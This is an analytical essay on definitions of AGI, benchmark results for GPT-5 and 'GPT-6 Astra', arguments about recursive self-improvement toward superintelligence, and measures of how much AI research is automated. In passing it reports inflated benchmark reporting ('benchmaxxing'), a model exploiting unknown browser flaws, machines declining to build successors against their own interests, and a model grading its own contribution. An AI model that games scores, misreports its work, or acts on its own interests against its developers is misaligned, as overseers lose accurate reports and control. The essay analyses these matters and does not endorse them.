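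Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, classify systems by performance and by generality. One of their principles, in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, is to judge capabilities and not the processes behind them, which leaves Searle's question aside. The performance levels are:

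| Level | Name | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | None |
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4 | Virtuoso (later renamed Exceptional) | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than all humans |

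A narrow system has to reach a level on only one task or a limited set of tasks, while a general system has to reach it across most tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as an example of a virtuoso narrow system. General systems from around 2024 were only at the emerging level. The scale is demanding because it compares systems with skilled adults, and a program that translates better than most people may still translate worse than most translators. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in the 2025 paper, criticised the scale for treating generality as either narrow or general and proposed five degrees based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered.

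A different approach borrows from intelligence testing. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test data. From it they take ten broad abilities, describe test tasks for each, and give each ability 10% of the total, so that 100% means AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

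| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

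Long-term memory storage is the ability to keep what one has learned from recent experience, such as the name of a person met yesterday. Both models had almost none of this ability. Users can partly make up for this by putting whole documents into the model's context window, the text it can take into account at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which one strength hides a weakness. They expect this workaround to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

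The total can therefore mislead, because a successor to GPT-5 that was perfect at everything except memory storage would score 90% and still forget every conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues give the same warning and recommend publishing the full profile with the score. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that cannot retain anything between sessions should count as generally intelligent. The answer depends partly on how one combines the ten results. The total is a simple average, so strengths make up for gaps. Multiplying the results instead would give GPT-5 a total of zero, because it scores zero on memory storage.

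One advantage of the definition is that it fixes the ten abilities beforehand, so a company cannot pass by picking the tests that suit its model, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes. The same paper criticises the definition for not stating whether a system may wait for a person's instructions, which matters for claims that a machine can work alone. Graders also have some discretion, so two people could give the same model different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues published their scores in October 2025, before the 2026 models existed, so the 57% score is not an estimate for current systems.

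Their scale also cannot detect superhuman intelligence, because it stops at the level of a proficient adult. GPT-5 already gets the full 10% for mathematics, and a program that outclassed every living mathematician would get the same score. Even Level 5 on the DeepMind scale is a weaker condition than superintelligence, because a system only slightly better than every human would reach it, whereas a superintelligence has to be far better.

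DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), is closer to a usable test but has no results yet. It proposes giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then plotting where each system falls within the human range on ten mental faculties, from perception to social cognition. The three example profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. Existing benchmarks leave large gaps in attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). Burnell and colleagues also caution that a system in the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample covers the full range of human ability.

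### GPT-6 Astra's test results

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* and Business Standard reported these scores, most of which are OpenAI's own:

| Test | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Building working attacks on software | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter | Working out unfamiliar game-like environments | 99.9% |
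| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | Expert-level mathematical reasoning | 98% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | Working out unfamiliar game-like environments | 62.7% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complex system administration and software engineering | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | Multi-step business workflows across applications | 41.4% |

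ARC-AGI-3 appears twice because the same model took it under two sets of conditions. The test puts a system into an environment it has never seen, without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal. Human testers solve essentially all of these environments. According to Business Standard, the standard set-up removes the model's memory of its own reasoning after every move, so that models from different companies face equal conditions. The provider adapter lets Astra keep that reasoning, as a person would, which raised its score by 37 percentage points.

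A buyer comparing Astra with a rival's model needs the 62.7% figure, but 99.9% is the better measure of what Astra can do with suitable software around it. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing whole systems, including built-in tools. They admit that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

With the adapter, Astra also used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. That is good evidence that it learns better than humans in this kind of environment, but the environments are closed, follow fixed rules and always respond to the same move in the same way. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the test, does not regard a near-perfect score as proof of AGI. Its president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra the best model the foundation had tested but said he was not claiming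 it was AGI.

The FrontierMath score is impressive in a different way, because most people could not solve any of the problems. It is evidence that Astra surpasses nearly everyone at hard problems with checkable answers, but it does not measure the ability to choose worthwhile problems, which is also part of a mathematician's work.

Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. This is clear progress, but comparing Astra with people would require human scores and times on the same tasks. Without them, 72.6% could be above or below human level.

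Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, reported less favorable results. Live Science reports that Astra scored the same as Sol on the firm's general index. It did worse than Sol on customer support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning across long documents. OpenAI's internal tests found that Astra's rate of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, was 4.2%, down from 12.2% for Sol, while Artificial Analysis measured 51%, down from 92%. The two testers' rates differ so widely that such a percentage means little without a description of the test.

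### Brockman's suggestion that AGI had arrived

At the launch, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman predicted that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about that time, and said that "it might be about this model". Business Standard notes that OpenAI did not formally claim this in its launch materials, although Live Science attributes a similar claim to the company's representatives.

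To meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter, Astra would have to outperform people at most economically valuable work with a high degree of autonomy. The published scores support its autonomy better than they support its outperforming people. OpenAI says Astra can fill out forms, build a website or install and troubleshoot software largely on its own once it has a goal. But it scored 41.4% on business workflows, which is hard to reconcile with outperforming people at most paid work unless people do even worse on the same tasks. Astra also fell in Artificial Analysis's ranking of models on workplace tasks from 44 occupations, though that ranking compares models with each other, not with human professionals.

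Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford University, objected to how OpenAI reported its numbers. An early draft for journalists had given the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, and after the launch OpenAI briefly changed the hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2.0% before changing it back. Reuel and Hardy suspected "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test with slightly different instructions, software or computing power to get the best possible score. Scores obtained this way show what a model can do under ideal conditions, not what a customer should expect. A 1.3-point difference on one test doesn't affect whether Astra is AGI, but the practice would matter more if it had raised all the scores.

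The published results do not show that Astra meets the other definitions. A "competent" general system on the DeepMind scale has to match the median skilled adult on most tasks, and only a few of Astra's results include a human comparison. To meet the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, Astra would need long-term memory of the kind GPT-5 lacked, and keeping its own reasoning from one move to the next within a game is a much smaller achievement. Even if Brockman turns out to be right, AGI is human-level AI, and a singularity in Vinge's sense requires superhuman intelligence.

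### Two errors in reading the scores

Superhuman scores in some fields do not show that an AI is superior in general, though this is a common inference. It often works for people, because someone who can solve research-level mathematics can almost certainly also remember yesterday's conversation. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories, a combination that hardly occurs in healthy people. Hendrycks and colleagues call such profiles "jagged" and find the strengths mainly where a model can draw on vast amounts of training data. A test result for a machine is therefore evidence about the tested ability and others very like it. Astra's perfect score for building software attacks is no reason to expect it can run an office, and its results on workflows suggest it would have trouble doing so.

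A machine can be superhuman in one field despite gaps in others, and denying this is the opposite error. AlphaGo's inability to hold a conversation did not make it worse at Go. When critics point to a chatbot's silly mistake, they show that it is not better than people at everything. That rebuts a claim of superintelligence, but not a claim about one field. According to OpenAI, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws in V8, the engine that runs program code in Google's browser. Its score on business workflows has no bearing on whether those flaws were real.

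People also have gaps in their abilities. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on even one of their ten faculties has significant cognitive weaknesses. By that standard, at least half of all people have significant weaknesses, since half are below the median on reasoning alone. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. The faculties are related, so the real share is larger, but being above the median on everything is still not a fair description of "human-level". Hendrycks and colleagues set a similarly strict standard for a full score, which requires mastery of all the tested abilities, something a college degree does not guarantee.

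The second error matters for the singularity because a machine may not need every human ability to change the pace of research. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Another, "recursive AI", could do all of AI research and development without human input and produce markedly more advanced systems. Such a machine could be hopeless at music and visual puzzles, as long as it could do the work of AI researchers.

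## Testing the argument that human-level AI leads to superhuman AI

A machine that could do all the work of AI researchers would still not be a superhuman intelligence. People who expect such a machine to lead to superhuman intelligence usually rely on an argument that I. J. Good published in 1965. The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument in 2010 in a form that makes its assumptions easier to find. Much of the later dispute is about the assumption that a rise in intelligence brings a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent machines.

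### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore better than any person at designing machines.
3. People designed the first such machine, so a better designer could make a machine that surpasses it.
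4. The new machine could do the same in turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often leave out this condition. *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) ends its quotation from Good just before it. The omission matters because the four steps don't show that the condition would be met. They concern ability, and an excellent designer need not be docile. Even a docile machine could be wrong about how to control its successors, so people would need some way to judge its advice.

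The second step follows from Good's definition, but the definition limits what the argument can show. An ultraintelligent machine is already superhuman, so Good described how progress would continue from there and didn't explain how human-level AI would lead to such a machine. He also compared the machine with one person at a time, but thousands of people develop AI together. A machine could be a better designer than each of them and still be worse than all of them combined.

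The fourth step is the weakest, because an endless series of better machines can produce only a small total gain in intelligence. The computer scientist Toby Walsh pointed this out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). If the first improvement raises intelligence from 1 to 1.5 and each later improvement is half as large as the one before, intelligence approaches 2 but never reaches it. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but his argument needs a further premise about the size of the improvements.

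### Chalmers's version

Chalmers's argument starts lower, at human level. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
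3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, which he considered cautious. He supports the first premise partly by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Even so, he said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

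Every premise carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, an energy shortage, a lack of interest or a successful ban. Machines might also decline to build successors, because people designed them to decline or because they realise that successors would be against their interests. Chalmers does not count every possible obstacle as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

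Chalmers thought that motives were the most likely thing to prevent superhuman AI. But when he discussed the subject at the US military academy at West Point, the consensus was that the American government would not block the research, for fear that a foreign power would get there first. His argument still allows for people deciding to stop. Someone can accept all three premises, and so accept that machines would have certain abilities, while believing that people can and should prevent the use of those abilities.

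The conclusion also leaves open whether the superintelligence would be separate from people. Chalmers counts a person with a brain implant as artificial, so a sufficiently enhanced person would qualify as AI+. Vinge calls this route intelligence amplification. Chalmers suspects that it would be only a first stage, because living tissue limits how fast a brain can run.

### Whether a method could reach human level and stop there

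The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to produce greater intelligence. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make them more intelligent. Copying a brain into a computer isn't clearly extendible either, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Such copies could still run on faster hardware or help researchers find an extendible method.

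Chalmers expects machine learning to be extendible, because engineers who have trained a human-level system can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. A critic could deny this by claiming that human intelligence is at or near the highest level possible, that it is at a local peak that small changes cannot improve on, or that people can build minds as good as their own but no better. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution had recently reached the limit of what physics allows, and Chalmers finds none of these claims very plausible.

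Game-playing programs provide some direct evidence for his view. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, passed the best human players and kept improving, so human ability was not a limit in those games. The evidence is weaker for systems that learn mainly by imitating human writing, because a machine that perfectly imitated human experts would be about as good as they are. Surpassing them takes something other than imitation.

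### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Both versions of the argument compare machines on a scale of intelligence, and the choice of scale affects the result. If four generations score 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, their progress looks like an explosion. On a logarithmic scale, the same four score 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is steady progress. Walsh raised this problem, according to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), and Chalmers concedes that his argument will fail on some scales. He therefore allows only scales that agree well enough with ordinary judgments of intelligence. That rules out perverse scales, but we can't use ordinary judgment to decide whether one machine is twice or ten times as intelligent as another.

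Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on general intelligence. It requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, since better programmers can write programs that program even better than they do. It also requires that this ability be connected to something people care about, such as doing science. If programming ability explodes and scientific ability depends on it closely enough, scientific ability will explode too.

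This more precise version shows where the argument could fail. Different mental abilities tend to go together in people, but they need not in machines. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories. An explosion in programming ability might therefore leave other abilities almost unchanged. Chalmers replies that the connection can be indirect, since an AI that is superb at programming but bad at biology might still be able to build a system that is good at biology. He calls the strength of such connections an open question, and considers an explosion in scientific ability more plausible than one in happiness.

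### Whether design ability keeps pace with intelligence

The third premise requires the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design a successor 1.1 times as intelligent as itself, the nth generation is 1.1ⁿ times as intelligent as the starting point. After 49 generations this multiple exceeds 100, the figure Chalmers uses as an example of superintelligence. If the gains instead shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above the starting point.

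The thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. Chalmers says an opponent's most promising approach is perhaps to argue that it fails. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his article concentrated on this objection.

*The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes a more basic objection from Walsh, who thinks the argument confuses the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at that task. A great chess player is not necessarily a great chess teacher, let alone able to redesign a brain to play better. But the two abilities largely coincide in a machine whose task is AI research, so the objection applies most strongly to machines that excel at something else.

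Even if the thesis is true, it gives no dates. Chalmers gets those from a separate idea, the speed explosion. Suppose that designers need two years of working time to double the speed of computers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would stop the doubling before speeds became infinite. A more immediate problem is that the calculation counts only the time the designers spend thinking. It leaves out steps such as building a chip factory, which faster thinking does not speed up.

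### Thorstad's objections

The most thorough critique of the third premise is *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), by David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he argues that we have no good reason to expect their intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours.

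Part of his case is that claims of very fast, sustained growth need strong evidence because such growth is rare. What happened to the population curve is one example. He also gives reasons to expect a slowdown. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, much as people fishing in a pond catch the easy fish first. He argues that the remaining discoveries would be harder for machines too, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves. A single step that is hard to speed up can also delay the whole process, and energy, materials and the size of atoms set physical limits.

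Thorstad's last reason is that performance has risen much more slowly than computing power. He cites research showing that exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of 33 million. He doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

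This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it again depends on the choice of scale. Ratings in chess and Go are logarithmic. On the usual formula, a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score ten times the opponent's, and an 800-point lead makes it a hundred times. A program that gains the same number of points every year is therefore improving linearly in rating but exponentially in the ratio of expected scores, and both are reasonable measures. Thorstad would presumably reply that people who predict an explosion have to name the measure they mean, and few of them have.

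Thorstad is most convincing on the positive evidence for proportionality, since Chalmers offered little. Chalmers compared Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, with an average person. He suggested that the difference in their ability was relatively small, but that Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show what happens after many rounds of improvement. Some of Turing's contemporaries were also probably more intelligent than he was but far worse at designing computers, so the example does not show that intelligence and design ability are connected.

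Thorstad also examines the model in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. If optimisation power rises in proportion to the machine's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom also assumed that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a machine twice as intelligent is twice as easy to improve. The growth rate is then proportional to the square of intelligence, and in this model intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time.

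Bostrom defended the assumption by supposing that capacity doubles every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and advances in software. Constant effort would have meant that recalcitrance was falling, but chip makers had to raise their effort about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014 to keep the doublings coming. Thorstad concludes that the history of chips is evidence that recalcitrance rose, whereas Bostrom needed it to fall.

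### Replies to Thorstad

One reply is that he has refuted an unnecessarily strong claim. In *rebooting the singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a philosopher summarises a paper written with Tom Davidson of Forethought. The post distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the singularity hypothesis and argues that the weak one is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. The abstract of a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, similarly describes the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but describes it as credible that recursive self-improvement could bring changes that matter for safety within a short time.

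Thorstad's own figures support this reply. He notes that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow for an explosion. But that is fast enough for Chalmers, who uses "soon after" to mean within decades. Chalmers adds that a limited rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed would have some of the same effects as an explosion.

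Another reply is that diminishing returns alone do not prevent acceleration. If each doubling of ability takes 50% more research effort than the last but also doubles the effort available, progress still speeds up. Whether AI research behaves like this is an empirical question. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) finds it plausible that returns to software research are high enough for hyperbolic growth, but calls the evidence inconclusive. It also cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence.

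The replies also have a weak point. Davidson and his co-author assume that twice as many copies of an AI researcher do about twice as much research. A commenter on the forum post objected that each newly hired researcher brings new ideas and training, while copies of an AI are identical. The post's author answered that clones of one talented engineer could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a laboratory hiring ordinary people runs out of excellent candidates and has to accept worse ones. The commenter agreed that a few clones would help, but replied that a company staffed entirely by them would share all the engineer's blind spots and become a "groupthink factory". Both effects are real, but neither side offered a measurement of their size.

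### Why a system needs an independent signal of correctness

A machine can easily produce a different successor. To produce a better one, it needs some way to tell which changes are improvements. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, set out what happens to language models without one. Suppose the successor learns only to reproduce the old model's output. Its average error in training, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

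H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

where Q is the old model's distribution of outputs and R the successor's. H(Q) measures how varied the old outputs are, and the successor cannot change it. D(Q‖R) measures how far the successor departs from the old model, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The best possible result of this training is therefore an exact copy. If the old model gets a question right 70% of the time, a perfect student of its answers also gets it right 70% of the time.

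Real training uses a finite number of examples, which makes matters worse. In the simplest model, each generation learns only from N samples of the previous one and loses an average of 1/N of the remaining diversity. With 100 samples per generation, about 37% of the original diversity is left after 100 generations. Rare outputs disappear first, and eventually only one output remains. Researchers call this degeneration model collapse.

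A little outside information can prevent it. Zenil and colleagues consider a model that mixes its own output with data from the world in each round. If the share of outside data falls from a half to a third to a quarter and so on, the original error still shrinks toward zero, and only 1% of it is left after 99 rounds. If the share falls faster, from a quarter to a ninth to a sixteenth and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. Outside data can shrink to a tiny fraction of the total and still eliminate the error, as long as the sum of its shares over all rounds grows without limit.

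None of this requires a person. Zenil and colleagues write that the problem is not that humans have left the loop, but that the world or some other independent check has. Two cases show how a machine can improve without human judgment:

- **Games.** AlphaZero generated all its own games, but it could not change the rules of chess or decide that a lost position was a win.
- **Formal proof.** A proof checker is a program that tests every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. It rejects an invalid step no matter how confident the model is. (People can use the same checkers to verify work they could not have done themselves.)

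Much of AI research has a signal of this kind too. For example, researchers can time a new algorithm to see whether it runs faster. The hard case is open-ended research, where nobody knows in advance what success would look like. A scientist who studies an unfamiliar process has to decide what to measure, which instruments to build and which apparent patterns come from faulty equipment. A machine doing this work would have to keep improving its own tests. The more of those tests it controls, the greater the risk that it accepts wrong results because they pass its own tests. Experiments can still correct these errors, but they are often slow and expensive.

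Experience with language models fits this account. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, report that the gains from most attempts at self-improvement level off quickly. One well-known method, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers, stopped helping after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often failed to correct their reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Several of these results date from 2023 and 2024, so they are better evidence about the method than about what 2026 models can do.

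Zhang and colleagues suspect a deeper barrier. They propose that sustained self-improvement requires a system to have a sufficiently complete description of itself, by analogy with von Neumann's argument that machines below a certain complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build more complex ones. This may be true of a machine that rewrites its own code, but it is less clearly true when one machine designs another, as in Good's argument. People built programs that beat them at chess without having a complete description of their own brains.

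### Improving the parts and sustaining the whole

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman raises a different objection in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), an essay published after OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026. He accepts that many of the results are correct but argues that they do not show that AI can sustain its own improvement.

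Klainerman grants that machines have improved many components of AI systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a program that rewrites its own software for writing code and tests each change on programming benchmarks. Some changes also make it better at finding further changes. AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train the language model it runs on. But people directed this work and supplied the objectives. He considers it a radically different achievement to set up a process that keeps going with only computing resources, power and data.

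He draws a comparison with attempts to create life from simple chemicals. After seventy years, chemists can make many of a cell's components but cannot get them to sustain one another. Reactions that work in isolation may fail when combined. In one experiment he cites, adding one more compound sharply reduced the yield.

The comparison supports the modest conclusion that success with the parts is poor evidence of success with the whole, but it is less useful as a guide to how hard the whole will be. Chemists have to start a process that does not exist in their flasks, whereas AI companies already have a working improvement loop of people and machines and can replace the human parts one at a time. Researchers would need to measure whether the last few parts are much harder to replace than the first.

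Klainerman also asks what objective a machine could have optimised to discover calculus or quantum mechanics. No score existed in 1915 that would have led step by step from Newton's physics to Einstein's. But observations could test Einstein's theory once he had thought of it, and it accounted for an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's did not. Klainerman is right that nobody has shown that machines can regularly produce such theories, but this does not show that they cannot.

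### Which parts survive, and for which definitions

The argument supports two conclusions fairly well. There is no good reason to expect machines to stop at the human level, at least where developers can extend their methods and something outside the machine judges the results. And a machine that designs AI better than people do could probably make further gains for some generations. Nobody has shown that the gains would stay proportionate long enough to reach superintelligence, and Thorstad's objections are good reasons to doubt that they would.

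How much this amounts to depends on the definition of the singularity. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) separates two that are far apart: machine intelligence that exceeds human intelligence, and machine intelligence that approaches infinity in finite time. Other definitions need other things:

| Definition of the singularity | Are the surviving parts enough? |
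|---|---|
| Machines more intelligent than any person | Yes, given human-level AI, an extendible method and a sound signal in most fields |
| Superhuman intelligence, far above the best human minds | Only if the gains last for many generations |
| Intelligence explosion | No, because each generation must also arrive faster than the last |
| Infinite intelligence on a finite date | No, and physics probably forbids it |
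| Accelerating technological change or economic growth | No, because the gains would also have to spread beyond AI research |
| Loss of human control | No, because the premises concern ability |

The argument also doesn't require people to be absent from the improvement loop. People and machines in a laboratory could design each generation of AI together and still produce increasingly capable systems, at a pace that depends partly on the people.

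## Measuring how much of AI development people still do

In 2026 the leading laboratories use both people and AI systems to develop AI, and several have published figures for the AI systems' share of the work. The figures range from over 80% to almost nothing, depending on whether the measure is lines of code, projects or research plans. Nearly all of them come from companies reporting on themselves, and the companies use different definitions.

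### The steps, and who carries them out

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, lists more than sixty tasks that make up AI research and development (R&D). The list is modelled on O\*NET, a database economists use to study the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs. The paper groups its tasks into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

OpenAI used this scheme to sort the output of its coding agents, AI systems that work through a programming task over many steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that the agents' output grew in every category between January and August. Code was the largest category in January, and technical help and experiment monitoring have grown notably since. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of the output.

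OpenAI measured the output in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. This probably understates the agents' part in planning, because a decision takes fewer words than the program that carries it out. But OpenAI also says that people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, go through the same work step by step and note where AI already helps. Their account and OpenAI's suggest roughly this division of labour:

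| Step | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Suggests ideas; in limited tests, predicts which of two ideas will score better | Set priorities and pick the questions |
| Designing experiments | Drafts designs, generates data | Judge whether the experiment can answer the question |
| Writing code | Writes much or most of it | Specify and review it |
| Running experiments | Fixes faults, watches runs | Take charge of large training runs |
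| Interpreting results | Draws graphs, finds patterns across runs | Decide what a result means and whether to pursue it |
| Deciding what to train | Little | Choose which changes go into the next model |
| Approving release | Helps with testing | Decide whether to deploy |

AI does more of the work when an experiment has a clear score. The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself* describes an experiment in which M2.7, made by the company MiniMax, worked alone for more than 100 rounds to make another model better at coding. In each round it analysed failures, changed the code, tested the result and decided whether to keep the change. MiniMax reported a 30% gain on its internal tests. M2.7 interpreted the results and made decisions, but people had chosen the goal and the test.

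### Why 80% of the code is not 80% of the decisions

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared code base in May 2026. Chan and colleagues note that Google has put the AI-generated share of its new code at 50%. Both figures are self-reported, and neither shows who decided what the code should do.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model gets better at mathematics if its training data contain fewer near-identical documents. The experiment takes 1,000 lines of code. Claude writes 800 of them, which load the documents, compare them, start the training runs and draw the graphs. The researcher makes five decisions:

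- to study duplicates and not something else;
- to treat two documents as duplicates if they share 90% of their text;
- to use a particular set of mathematics problems as the test;
- to accept a gain of one percentage point as real and not as noise;
- to use the method for the next large model.

The 90% is one number in one line of code. If the researcher had set it to 50%, the program might have deleted much useful text and the experiment might have failed, even with the other 999 lines unchanged. The decisions to study duplicates and to use the method afterwards do not appear in the code. Claude has written 80% of the code but made none of the five decisions, and it could write the remaining 200 lines without making any of them.

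The share of code written by AI can also understate AI's role. If a researcher asks Claude which experiment would be most worthwhile, follows the advice and types the program by hand, AI's share of the code is 0%, even though Claude made the most important decision.

People may write as much code as before even when AI writes most of it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's code output has risen eightfold, but the real gain in productivity is unclear. If a team used to write 1,000 lines a week and now merges 8,000, of which Claude writes 80%, people write 1,600 lines, more than before. The new code may also include some that nobody would have bothered to write when it took more effort.

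People now spend more of their effort reading code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Someone who spends a day checking a program Claude wrote and approves it unchanged has contributed no lines of code, even though the program could not have gone into use without that review.

### Work that AI leads, and work that needs help

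Measuring whole tasks comes closer to showing how much of AI development people still do. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the share of its AI R&D work that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic grades that 26% as automation level 4, which people still supervise.

Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 to 5, also uses the label "Leads", for level 4. At level 3 ("Collaborates"), AI does large parts of a task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and combines the parts. At level 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and corrects the AI and approves the output. AI works with little or no human involvement only at level 5. If Anthropic uses "leads" in the same sense, people were involved in all of the 26%.

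The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may overstate how much the models improved. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement would have raised them all to level 4 at about the same time. The share also depends on how one weights the tasks. Repairing ten failed experiments may take more hours than deciding which ten to run, but the decision may matter more. Anthropic says it used its own models to make the ratings, so Claude was in effect rating its own contribution.

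Such shares are of little use for comparing companies. In March 2026, MiniMax said that M2.7 covered 30 to 50% of the workflow of one of its research teams, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. By MiniMax's own account, M2.7 did worse than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on a set of machine learning competitions, yet Anthropic had put its own share at under 1% in February. "Covering" a workflow is evidently a much looser standard than leading the work.

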